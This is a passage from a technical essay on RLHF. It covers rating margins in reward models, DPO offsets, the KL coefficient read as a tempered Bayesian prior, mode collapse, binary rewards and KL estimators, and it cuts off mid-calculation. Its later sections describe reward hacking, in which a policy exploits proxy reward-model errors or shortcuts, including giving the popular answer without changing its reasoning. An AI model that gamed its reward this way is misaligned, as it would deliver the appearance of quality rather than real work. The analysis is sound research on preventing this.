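Half a point is a small gain, and the table has no error ranges. With the small margins, accuracy rose by 1.3 points on the pairs that were already easiest and by about half a point on each of the other grades. Tripling the margins barely changed the average, which is unsurprising because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

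The margins had a clearer effect on the scores, which split into two peaks, more sharply with the large margins. Meta's report warns that reinforcement-learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a change and recommends work on calibrating rewards. A developer who tuned m by accuracy alone would miss the change, because accuracy doesn't measure whether the gaps between scores are inflated.

Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. Meta still collected four grades of preference strength, but used only pairs rated "better" or "significantly better" for both reward modeling and DPO. This filter is equivalent to giving each pair a weight of 0 or 1. It also reduces how much the margins would vary, since the remaining pairs would have had margins of only 2/3 or 1 under the small scheme.

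Wang and colleagues compared the losses most directly by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 6,766 pairs with each one. They trained once from scratch and once from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings. They scored the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers.

| Loss | From scratch | Starting from the rating model |
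|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The rating model scored 93.0 by itself, so only the scaled loss improved on it. The relative weights of the pairs seem to matter, since larger steps alone probably don't explain the advantage. Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates and used AdamW, an optimizer that largely cancels any constant factor in the loss.

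However, for each run, they tested the last checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss, then reported whichever scored best on RewardBench. Choosing checkpoints on the test set raises every score by an unknown amount, so a lead of about one point is hard to judge. The plain and margin losses tied overall, but with the margin, the safety score rose from 90.5 to 94.6 and the reasoning score fell from 97.9 to 94.8.

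The inflation in the worked example could not have shown up in the data, because filtering removed every pair whose retained ratings favoured different answers. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings, dropped the pair if these spanned more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. They then dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. No rating of zero existed, so the only opposed ratings within two points of each other were −1 and +1, and the average of any mixture of those rounds to zero. On such a training set, all three losses keep falling as the gaps grow, so they differ in which pairs' gaps they widen and how strongly.

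The follow-up dataset paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), adopted the scaled loss, citing this comparison. It also called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models. Top scores had passed 95%, and some tasks contained giveaways, such as correct maths answers formatted differently from wrong ones. The evidence for the scaled loss therefore comes largely from a benchmark that the group using this loss has since abandoned.

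### Offsets in DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* sets its offset to

offset = alpha × log(score of chosen − score of rejected),

with alpha = 1 in the main experiments. The stated aim is to make the model favour the chosen answer by at least the offset. But the logarithm is negative whenever the scores differ by less than 1. In the experiment on film reviews, a sentiment classifier gave each text a score between 0 and 2, so the offset could never exceed log 2, or 0.69, and a pair 0.2 apart got −1.61. For many pairs the method asks for less separation than plain DPO does.

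The offset therefore behaves much like a sample weight. At the start of training, when Delta is zero, plain DPO pushes on every pair with a strength of 0.5. With the offset, the push is 0.17 for a pair whose scores differ by 0.2 and 0.64 for a pair whose scores differ by 1.8. Once Delta is large for a pair, the push is almost exactly proportional to the score difference, as it would be if that difference multiplied the loss.

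Amini, Vieira and Cotterell judged the method by the trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the reference policy. They trained many models with different values of beta and kept those on the Pareto front, meaning that no other run had both a higher reward and a lower divergence. This trade-off is a better test than reward alone, because a margin can raise reward just by moving the model further from the reference. The offset method produced 100%, 66% and 100% of the points on the front in the review task with 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs, and 100%, 100% and 57% in a toxicity-reduction task with 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 pairs. Plain DPO barely reduced toxicity on the two smaller datasets, whereas the offset method cut it almost in half.

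These results favour the offset, at least with little data and when the same automatic scorer sets the offset and evaluates the models. The scaling function matters too. The models reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 when the offset used the logarithm of the score difference, but only at around 1 when it used the raw difference, which is never negative. Raising alpha towards 1 increased both reward and divergence.

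The evidence from human ratings is weaker. On summaries of Reddit posts, a model trained with offsets based on people's quality scores beat plain DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 prompts per temperature, only the 62% result differs clearly from an even split.

Wang and colleagues also tried all three losses in DPO on the HelpSteer2 preferences. The plain, margin and scaled versions scored nearly the same on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, at 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with error ranges of about three points either way. The best margin run had beta = 0.001, so a margin of 3 would require a log-ratio gap Delta of 3,000 to bring the loss down to 0.69. Unless Delta runs into the hundreds, the gradient weight on each pair stays close to sigmoid(m), which is 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the three grades, so the margin acts as a mild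 and nearly fixed sample weight.

Annotators can compare preferences with each other, which avoids choosing the margins by hand. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) takes two labelled pairs, say A over B and C over D, and has annotators judge which preference is stronger. If it is A over B, the model's current gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. The method treats that gap as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by reversing the weaker preference. It also limits the margin to a fixed range and computes it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

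The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with six random seeds per method, and preferences that language models had scored. In one version, each pair served as the stronger preference equally often. Another version compared pairs at random, so pairs with strong preferences served as the stronger one more often. A separate reward model judged the generated answers.

| Method | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against plain DPO |
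|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.15% | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.18% | 54.9% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.85% | 61.3% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.05% | 53.7% |
| Preference comparisons, equal | 79.97% | 57.8% |
| Preference comparisons, random | 71.09% | 62.4% |

The scaled loss ranks existing answers slightly more accurately than the score-based margin but does clearly worse in generation, so the RewardBench result for reward models doesn't carry over to DPO here.

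Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the equal-representation version's jump to 80% accuracy may come mainly from training on more comparisons among weak preferences, rather than from the strength information. When they replaced the strength labels with coin flips, that version's accuracy rose slightly. However, random labels lowered win rates for both versions, so the strength information does seem to help generation.

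In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 compared the preferences directly, and its answers matched the order implied by the dataset's scores 75.4% of the time. The random version won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, and the score-based margin won 56.9%. No people supplied strength labels in either experiment, so neither tested whether human annotators can compare preferences reliably.

### Intensity, certainty or ease of judgment

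Suppose two answers are identical except that one misspells a word. Annotators will find the comparison easy and be certain of their choice, but they may hardly care about the difference. A rating of "much better" could reflect how easy the comparison was, how certain the annotator was, or how much the difference mattered to them, and each would call for a different correction.

If ratings measure certainty, they should change the target probability. Suppose follow-up labels showed that annotators agree on 60% of "slightly better" pairs and 95% of "much better" pairs. The matching reward gaps would be 0.41 and 2.94, and training should stop widening each gap once it reaches that value. If ratings measure how easily people spot a difference, a strong rating suggests a small noise scale for that pair, and forcing a wide reward gap would mistake an easy comparison for a large difference in quality.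 Ratings would directly justify a larger reward gap only if they measured the intensity of the preference, and even then someone would have to choose the unit.

Annotation guidelines tend to mix these meanings. In Wang and colleagues' guidelines for HelpSteer2, "slightly better" covers minor differences and matters of personal taste, where people can be expected to disagree. "Much better" applies when only one answer is correct or only one follows all the instructions, so it depends on the type of error rather than how strongly the annotator prefers an answer. In their example of a "much better" pair, the losing answer used capital list markers instead of the lower-case ones requested, and also got facts wrong. If two answers are otherwise tied, annotators should rate the shorter one slightly better, so some of these labels reflect a tie-break rule rather than a preference.

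The results by grade also don't show whether strength ratings track the gap, the noise or both. Without any margin, Llama 2's reward model matched annotators on 79.1% of "significantly better" pairs and 54.5% of near-ties. Meta found that annotators also agreed with each other more when the answers were clearly different. Strong ratings therefore go with consistent choices, but consistency depends on d/s, so a larger gap, less noise or both could explain the pattern.

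Annotators also use the scale differently from project to project. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues found that ratings of general, science and coding answers clustered around "better" in either direction, while ratings of multilingual answers clustered around a tie. They suggest that one annotation company may have trained its staff to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation is enough alone. Scale AI, which supplied the stronger ratings, had also annotated HelpSteer2, where ratings clustered around a tie, and the coding prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones. A developer who pools such datasets and sets m = 2 for every "better" assumes that annotators meant the same thing by the word in each dataset.

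A direct test of what strength ratings measure would give the same pairs to many annotators, record their ratings and response times, and ask separately how sure they are and how much the difference matters. If the ratings correlate with agreement between annotators and speed of response, but not with how much annotators say the difference matters, they belong in the choice probability or the noise scale, not in a margin.

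## What the KL coefficient fixes at the optimum, and in what sense it is a prior strength

A margin can increase a reward gap, but how much that gap changes the language model depends on the KL coefficient, lambda. The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, so we can work out lambda's effect at the optimum, although real training may not reach it.

### Deriving the optimal policy

For a single prompt, let q(y) be the trained model's probability of giving answer y, and ref(y) the reference policy's. The objective is

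J(q) = sum over y of q(y) × [r(y) − lambda × log(q(y) / ref(y))].

Now define a candidate solution,

target(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/lambda) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = lambda × [log target(y) − log ref(y) + log Z].

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference terms and leaves

J(q) = lambda × log Z − lambda × KL(q ‖ target).

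The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals the target, so the target is the unique maximum. For any two answers Z cancels, and

log-odds of A over B = reference log-odds + (r(A) − r(B)) / lambda.

Multiplying lambda and every reward by the same constant multiplies the whole objective by that constant and leaves the optimum unchanged, so the optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to lambda. Since the units of a learned reward are arbitrary, a lambda of 0.1 in one paper and 0.3 in another may correspond to the same target.

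### Bayes' rule, with the evidence counted more than once

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as a prior, the exponentiated reward e^(r/lambda) as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. In its example, r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose the reference policy writes answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, and that A is inoffensive with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.9. With lambda = 1, the two answers get weights of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so B's share rises from 40% to 55%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure for the probability that the text is B, given that it is inoffensive.

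The match depends on lambda being 1. Korbak and colleagues derive it at that value and note that any other value can be absorbed into r. This is algebraically valid, but it changes the evidence. With lambda = 0.1, the formula raises each probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent readers had all passed the text, and B's share becomes 99.6%.

Raising lambda gives the prior more weight relative to the evidence, so "prior strength" is partly right as a name for it. The name is slightly misleading because lambda changes only the exponent on the evidence, which is 1/lambda, while the exponent on the reference policy is always 1. Statisticians call this a tempered posterior. Setting lambda to 2 counts the evidence at half weight, and setting it to 0.1 counts it ten times.

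The evidence here also doesn't grow with the number of preference labels. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, a thousand labels move a belief further than ten with the same split. Here the reward model first turns the labels into a reward gap. If 75% of annotators prefer A, the fitted gap settles near 1.1, and further labels make it more accurate without making it larger. Lambda also stays the same as labels are added, unless the developer changes it.

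### From a 75% preference to near certainty

With the noise scale s set to 1, a 75% preference corresponds to a reward gap of log 3, so the optimal policy's odds are the reference policy's odds multiplied by 3^(1/lambda). The table shows the result for 75% and 55% preferences when the reference policy gives both answers equal probability.

| lambda | Factor on the odds (75% preference) | A's share if 75% prefer A | A's share if 55% prefer A |
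|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 63% | 53% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 99.998% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10^47 | almost exactly 100% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for the coefficient, so the bottom two rows are the realistic ones. In those rows, a modest majority becomes a near certainty, even though the annotators' preferences are the same in every row.

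The same factor applies to groups of answers. If every answer that recommends A scores 1.1 higher than every answer that recommends B, then at lambda = 0.1 the odds of recommending A rise by a factor of 59,049, however many ways there are to word each recommendation.

These figures are very sensitive to the scale of the reward. If a developer divides all the scores by 3 and keeps lambda at 0.1, the 75% preference multiplies the odds by only 39. A rating margin increases this factor. With m = 3 whichever answer wins, the fitted gap for a 75% preference was 3.70, which multiplies the odds by about 10^16 at the same lambda.

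Whether near certainty is a bad result depends on why a quarter of the annotators chose B. If they hold a different view, the model almost never expresses it. If everyone prefers A and a quarter of the choices were slips, always answering A is correct. Slocum and colleagues compare the effect of a small coefficient in that case to a majority vote. They note that raters disagree on 37% of pairs in the dataset they use, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. We can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right, so we can't use them alone to determine the right lambda.

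Variety can also matter for questions that don't involve anyone's views. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. With an even reference policy and lambda = 0.1, the optimal model tries coordinates 1.7% of the time, so it needs 59 attempts on average to try them once, compared with 2.5 if it tried them 40% of the time. If people prefer one of two synonyms 52–48, the optimal model uses that synonym 69% of the time at lambda = 0.1 and 99.97% at 0.01. Slocum and colleagues' claim that it would use one synonym nearly all of the time, even if people barely care which, therefore holds only at the low end of their range. If preferences are exactly even, the reference policy's ratio stays the same.

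### Separating the prior from the sharpness

Lambda does two jobs at once, and Slocum and colleagues propose to separate them. The KL divergence from the reference policy equals a cross-entropy, which is low when the model writes text the reference policy finds likely, minus an entropy, which is high when the model's answers are varied. Giving the entropy a weight a and the cross-entropy a weight b changes the solution to

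target(y) proportional to ref(y)^(b/a) × e^(r(y)/a).

Setting a = b = lambda recovers the standard solution. With separate weights, a sets how many times the evidence counts. Changing b alone makes the prior stronger or weaker, so b is closer to a true prior strength than any other parameter in these objectives.

When a = 1, the evidence counts once and the model can represent preferences in proportion. In experiments on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models with b = 0.1, the best results came from values of a between 0.1 and 1. Quality fell at the top of the range, and Slocum and colleagues suggest noisy labels as one reason. Another reason follows from the formula. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the reference policy has an exponent of 0.1, so a garbled answer that is a million times less likely than a fluent one under that policy becomes only about four times less likely before rewards are applied.

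On the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions, where variety should help, the method beat plain DPO by 10% with 128 attempts per problem. Plain DPO did best on the easy and medium problems. On multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model more overconfident than it had been before preference training, and raising the entropy weight reversed this. Both results agree with the formula in direction, but neither tests its numerical predictions.

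### Is the reward a log-likelihood?

For the Bayesian reading to hold exactly, e^r has to be proportional to the probability of some event given the answer. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a natural event: annotators would prefer the answer to a fixed comparison answer, such as a canned refusal when the aim is harmlessness. If the comparison answer has reward r0, this probability is sigmoid(r − r0), so the log-likelihood is

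log sigmoid(r − r0).

Standard training uses r itself. Under Bradley-Terry, e^(r − r0) equals p / (1 − p), which is the odds of beating the comparison answer rather than the probability. The two are close when p is small, but odds have no upper limit. Suppose answer A beats the comparison answer 99.9% of the time and B beats it 99% of the time. With lambda = 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of A over B by about 10, whereas the log-likelihood multiplies them by 1.01. At lambda = 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.09. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

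The same problem arises when rewards are added together. Log-likelihoods of independent properties add up to the log-likelihood of having them all, but Bradley-Terry rewards do not add up this way. An answer that beats its comparison answers 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness has the same summed reward as one that beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness, although the chance of being good on both counts is 81% for the first answer and 45% for the second.

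Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with raw and transformed rewards at several KL coefficients, and the transformed reward gave higher win rates at the same divergence from the reference policy. This is good evidence that the transformation helps but weaker evidence for the Bayesian account of it, because any reward that levels off at the top reduces the gain from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

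If an annotator with noise scale 1 could see every possible answer at once and pick one, the probability of picking each answer would be e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all answers, under the usual extension of Bradley-Terry. The raw reward is therefore a log-likelihood, up to a constant, under this noise model and in units where s = 1. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, but taken literally, it implies lambda = 1 in these units, which is at least ten times the usual setting.

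### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take those choice probabilities as the goal. A model that matches preferences gives each answer the probability e^r / (sum of e^r). The optimal policy does this if lambda = 1 and the reference policy is uniform, meaning that it gives every answer the same probability. Any other exact match requires a coincidence between the reference policy and the rewards. At lambda = 0.5, for example, the reference policy would have to be proportional to e^(−r), favouring bad answers exactly as strongly as annotators favour good ones.

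Preference collapse means that a model virtually ignores minority preferences, and it can happen even with a perfect reward model. A lopsided reference policy can cause it at lambda = 1. If the reference policy favours B by 99 to 1 and 75% of annotators prefer A, the optimal model gives A only 3% of the time, because the prior outweighs the majority preference. A small coefficient can also cause collapse, even when the reference policy is balanced. At lambda = 0.1, a response that more than 70% of annotators prefer gets a probability above 99%.

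Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference policies are by having language models write two answers to each prompt and comparing the answers' probabilities. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one. If so, the result doesn't show that the reference policy ignores minority opinions. A long answer has a tiny probability partly because the same opinion can be expressed in a vast number of long wordings, and how well the policy represents that opinion depends on their total probability.

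A uniform reference policy would remove the bias but also the fluency. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. Their practical version applies the entropy bonus to answers to which the reference policy assigns reasonably high probability and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. At lambda = 1, much of the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's remained, though the mean divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model.

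They also defend coefficients other than 1 on the grounds that reward models are imperfect. Since only r/lambda matters, lambda could correct a reward whose gaps are the wrong size. But the flaw they mention is overfitting, which tends to make the gaps too large, and correcting that would take a lambda above 1. A lambda of 0.1 makes sense as a correction only if the gaps are ten times too small.

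### When the objective asks for a narrow model

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model flexible enough to match its target will end up as varied as the target, so an explanation for lost variety should start there. A common explanation starts instead with the direction of the KL divergence. The "reverse" direction, KL(trained ‖ reference), is said to favor a single peak, while the "forward" direction, KL(reference ‖ trained), is said to cover them all. The paper attributes this intuition to fitting simple curves that cannot match their target.

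The log-odds formula shows when the target is narrow. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1. With lambda = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the better answer is more than 10^43 times as likely as the other under the target. Perfect training would then produce a model with almost no variety in its answers.

If two answers have equal rewards, as two correct solutions to a maths problem usually do, the reward term vanishes and their odds are the same as under the reference policy. A correct answer that is 15 times less likely than another correct answer under the reference policy stays 15 times less likely at every value of lambda, so lowering the coefficient to encourage exploration does not change this ratio at the optimum.

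When the better answer is also the less likely one, lambda decides which of the two wins. In one simulation, the answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. They are equally likely in the target when

lambda = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) = 0.13,

and the simulated model did switch from the familiar answer to the better one between lambda = 0.15 and 0.10.

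GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several coefficients and seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula can't fully explain this, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s. A complete collapse onto either number is therefore not optimal unless the original model was already that lopsided. Their remedy raises the rewards of good but unlikely answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely in the target distribution. Many runs with this change produced the two numbers almost equally often at the same coefficients.

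Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes mode collapse. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and argues that the penalty only opposes it. The second account describes the formula better, since raising lambda always pulls the optimum back towards the reference policy. A fair criticism of the penalty is that its single coefficient can't increase variety without also keeping the policy closer to the reference policy.

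*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference policy could give keeps a nonzero probability. This is correct, but that probability can be negligible. At lambda = 0.01, a 75% preference leaves the minority answer with a probability of about 2 × 10^−48, so in practice it will never be sampled.

### Rewards of 0 or 1

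For maths and code, a program can often check the answer, giving a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. No annotators are involved, so lambda can't be a measure of their consistency here. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what it does instead. (Dymetman uses the symbol lambda for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so the values below are converted.)

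The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by e^(1/lambda) and rescales. If the reference policy passes with probability A, the optimal model passes with probability

A × e^(1/lambda) / (1 − A + A × e^(1/lambda)).

As lambda approaches zero, this approaches 1, and the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model: the reference policy with all failing answers removed and the rest in their original proportions. Bayes' rule gives this distribution when the evidence is "the answer passed". Counting that evidence many times doesn't change the result, because each answer's likelihood of passing is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a positive power leaves it the same. A tiny coefficient that would remove the influence of a 25% minority of annotators therefore leaves the relative odds of correct answers unchanged.

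The formula also shows that lambda sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence, so the total divergence at the optimum depends on the reference policy too. To reach a 90% pass rate, a reference policy that starts at 10% needs lambda = 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs about 0.46. With lambda = 0.23, a pass rate that starts at 90% rises to 99.9%. With this lambda, the KL divergence at the optimum is 1.76 when the pass rate starts at 10% and 0.10 when it starts at 90%. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target pass rate and computing lambda from it.

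All of this assumes that the language model can represent the target. If it can't, training has to settle for the best distribution within reach, and the objective ranks those by

pass rate − lambda × KL(model ‖ reference policy).

With a small lambda, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs almost any loss of variety. Memorising a few correct answers is an easier way to pass every time than reproducing all correct answers in their original proportions. Dymetman expects small coefficients to push such models towards a handful of answers, but calls this a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee.

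In a toy example, each sequence has three tokens, with three possible tokens at each position. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which 9 of the 27 do. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it chooses the third without access to the first.

| lambda | What the trained model writes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 37% of the time, with the rest spread widely |
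| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model would give nearly half its probability to the six passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. This model can't do that and still pass every time, because each middle token would have to go with a single first token, which allows at most three sequences. When Dymetman fitted the same kind of model to cover the whole filtered distribution, it passed only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference policy's 35%.

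The model's limits explain the fall from nine sequences to three, but not the fall from three to one. A mixture of 000, 111 and 222 passes as often as 000 alone and is closer to the reference policy, so the mixture scores higher on the objective at any positive lambda. The fall to one sequence must therefore come from the path gradient ascent took. Dymetman found a similar collapse in a model that could represent the target perfectly, and the collapse shrank substantially when training started from a solution for a larger coefficient.

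## What the KL penalty does during actual training

Dymetman could check training against the exact optimum because the toy example had only 27 possible sequences. A language model has too many possible answers for this comparison, so researchers instead track how good its answers are as training moves it away from the reference policy.

### The early-stopping result

Tracking quality this way takes a lot of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained the language model to maximise the score from one of these smaller models,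 called the proxy reward.

The proxy reward kept rising during training, while the gold reward rose and then fell. This pattern is called overoptimization. In runs without a KL penalty, the gold reward followed

gold reward = D × (c1 − c2 × log D),

where D is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and c1 and c2 are constants fitted to the results for each proxy. The curve peaks when log D = c1/c2 − 1, and any training beyond that point makes the answers worse.

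Gao and colleagues then repeated the training with several values of the KL coefficient lambda. With a larger lambda, the divergence levelled off sooner, but gold reward plotted against divergence followed the same curve in every run. A run with no penalty, stopped at the same divergence, would have had the same gold reward, so they describe the penalty's effect on gold reward as equivalent to early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

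The optimal-policy formula predicts the higher proxy reward, since the optimum has the highest proxy reward available at its divergence. But none of the extra proxy reward showed up as gold reward, so the result supports only part of the prior-strength reading. Lambda did limit how far the model moved, but a useful prior should also favor better models among those equally far from the reference policy, and Gao and colleagues found no measurable benefit of this kind. The penalty was also not fully interchangeable with early stopping, because the two gave different proxy rewards.

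Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Even their runs without a penalty used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discourages large changes from a recent version of the model and so also slows drift from the starting model. They don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the experiment can't show how lambda should change when annotators are inconsistent.

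Divergence is also a poor measure of how strongly training has optimized the reward, because its meaning depends on the training method. Picking the best of n answers by proxy reward gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for comparable gains.

### Same optimum, different models

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether training runs with the same optimum end up equally good. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

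Some runs replace the reference policy with the current model every 200 steps. If training converges between resets, each stage multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/lambda), up to rescaling. After k stages the total factor is e^(k × r/lambda), the same as for a single stage with coefficient lambda/k. For example, five stages at lambda = 0.3 have the same optimum as one stage at 0.06.

The two runs reached similar proxy rewards after about 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Ackermann and colleagues also tried a schedule that kept the original reference policy and cut the coefficient to lambda/i in stage i. At every stage, this schedule has the same optimum as resets. It performed better than a fixed coefficient but worse than resets.

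The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed coefficient | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets performed best by a wide margin in three of the four models. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward around the model. After each reset the gradient spikes, and it shrinks only once the reward has levelled off. By then the model has settled in a flat region, where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward and the proxy matches the gold model more closely. Resets then keep the model near that region, whereas the schedule keeps pulling it back towards the original reference policy.

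This doesn't refute the formula, which assumes that every stage converges, but it shows that lambda and the reward don't determine how good the trained model is. Resets also gave a higher gold reward than any fixed coefficient at the same divergence from the starting model, so gold reward isn't a function of divergence alone here, although it was in Gao and colleagues' runs.

### Does the penalty do more than stop early?

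Ackermann and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to testing whether the penalty does anything beyond early stopping. They trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and stopped every run early based on its win rate. Win rates were still higher with the penalty, at 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for the three model sizes, compared with 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2% without it.

This is decent evidence that the penalty can help, but the comparison slightly favours the penalised models. Ackermann and colleagues tried up to five coefficients for each penalised model and reported the best, while the unpenalised runs had no coefficient to tune. They also didn't compare the models at equal divergence.

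Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) had earlier reported in *SuperHF* that a KL penalty lowered reward somewhat but greatly reduced reward hacking, meaning exploitation of the reward model's mistakes. Their method fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring answers. They had no gold model and measured hacking by how similar the model's outputs were to one another.

| Experiment | Measure of quality | Basis of comparison | Finding |
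|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | gold reward model | equal divergence | no measurable gain from the penalty |
| Ackermann and colleagues, summaries | gold reward model | equal divergence | resets beat every fixed coefficient |
| Ackermann and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | GPT-4.1 nano as judge | each run stopped early | penalty beats no penalty |
| Mukobi and colleagues | similarity of outputs | different coefficients, divergence not matched | less hacking, somewhat less reward |

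Mukobi and colleagues' result is compatible with early stopping, since a model that moves less has less chance to exploit the reward model, regardless of what limits its movement. The AlpacaFarm result is harder to reconcile with early stopping, though only a comparison at equal divergence could resolve the question.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the amount of change but not its direction, which is one reason to expect little gain at equal divergence. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) assumes that reward hacking often comes from updates in the wrong direction. If the reward model wrongly scores a bad answer above its group's average, the update makes that answer more likely.

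Exploiting a flaw can also incur only a small penalty. Suppose the reference policy uses some shortcut in 1% of its answers, and training produces a model that always uses it but is otherwise unchanged. The divergence is log 100, or 4.6. At lambda = 0.04 the penalty is only 0.18, so the change improves the objective if the shortcut raises the reward by more than that. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this kind of collapse onto shortcuts that the reference policy already contains. When lambda was raised to 1 in that paper, the penalty held back all changes equally, including useful ones.

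*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a similar argument about models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. The KL penalty adds up over tokens, so changing a few answer tokens increases it much less than changing the reasoning before them. The model can therefore learn to give the popular answer while barely changing its reasoning.

### When the code penalises something else

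All of this assumes that the training code penalises the KL divergence. The exact divergence is an average over every possible answer, so the code has to estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the usual estimators can give a correct value and still push the model in the wrong direction.

The simplest estimator, K1, is the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a sampled answer to the reference policy's. Developers can either subtract lambda × K1 from the answer's reward or add lambda × K1 to the loss and differentiate it.

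In the earlier example, the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and the trained model gives A 90% and B 10%. K1 is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for A and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for B. Its average, weighted by the trained model's probabilities, is 0.37, the correct divergence.

If K1 goes into the reward, A gets a small deduction and B gets a bonus, so training moves probability from A back to B. Per unit of lambda, the push on the log-odds of A is

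0.9 × 0.59 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1.61) × (−0.9) = 0.20,

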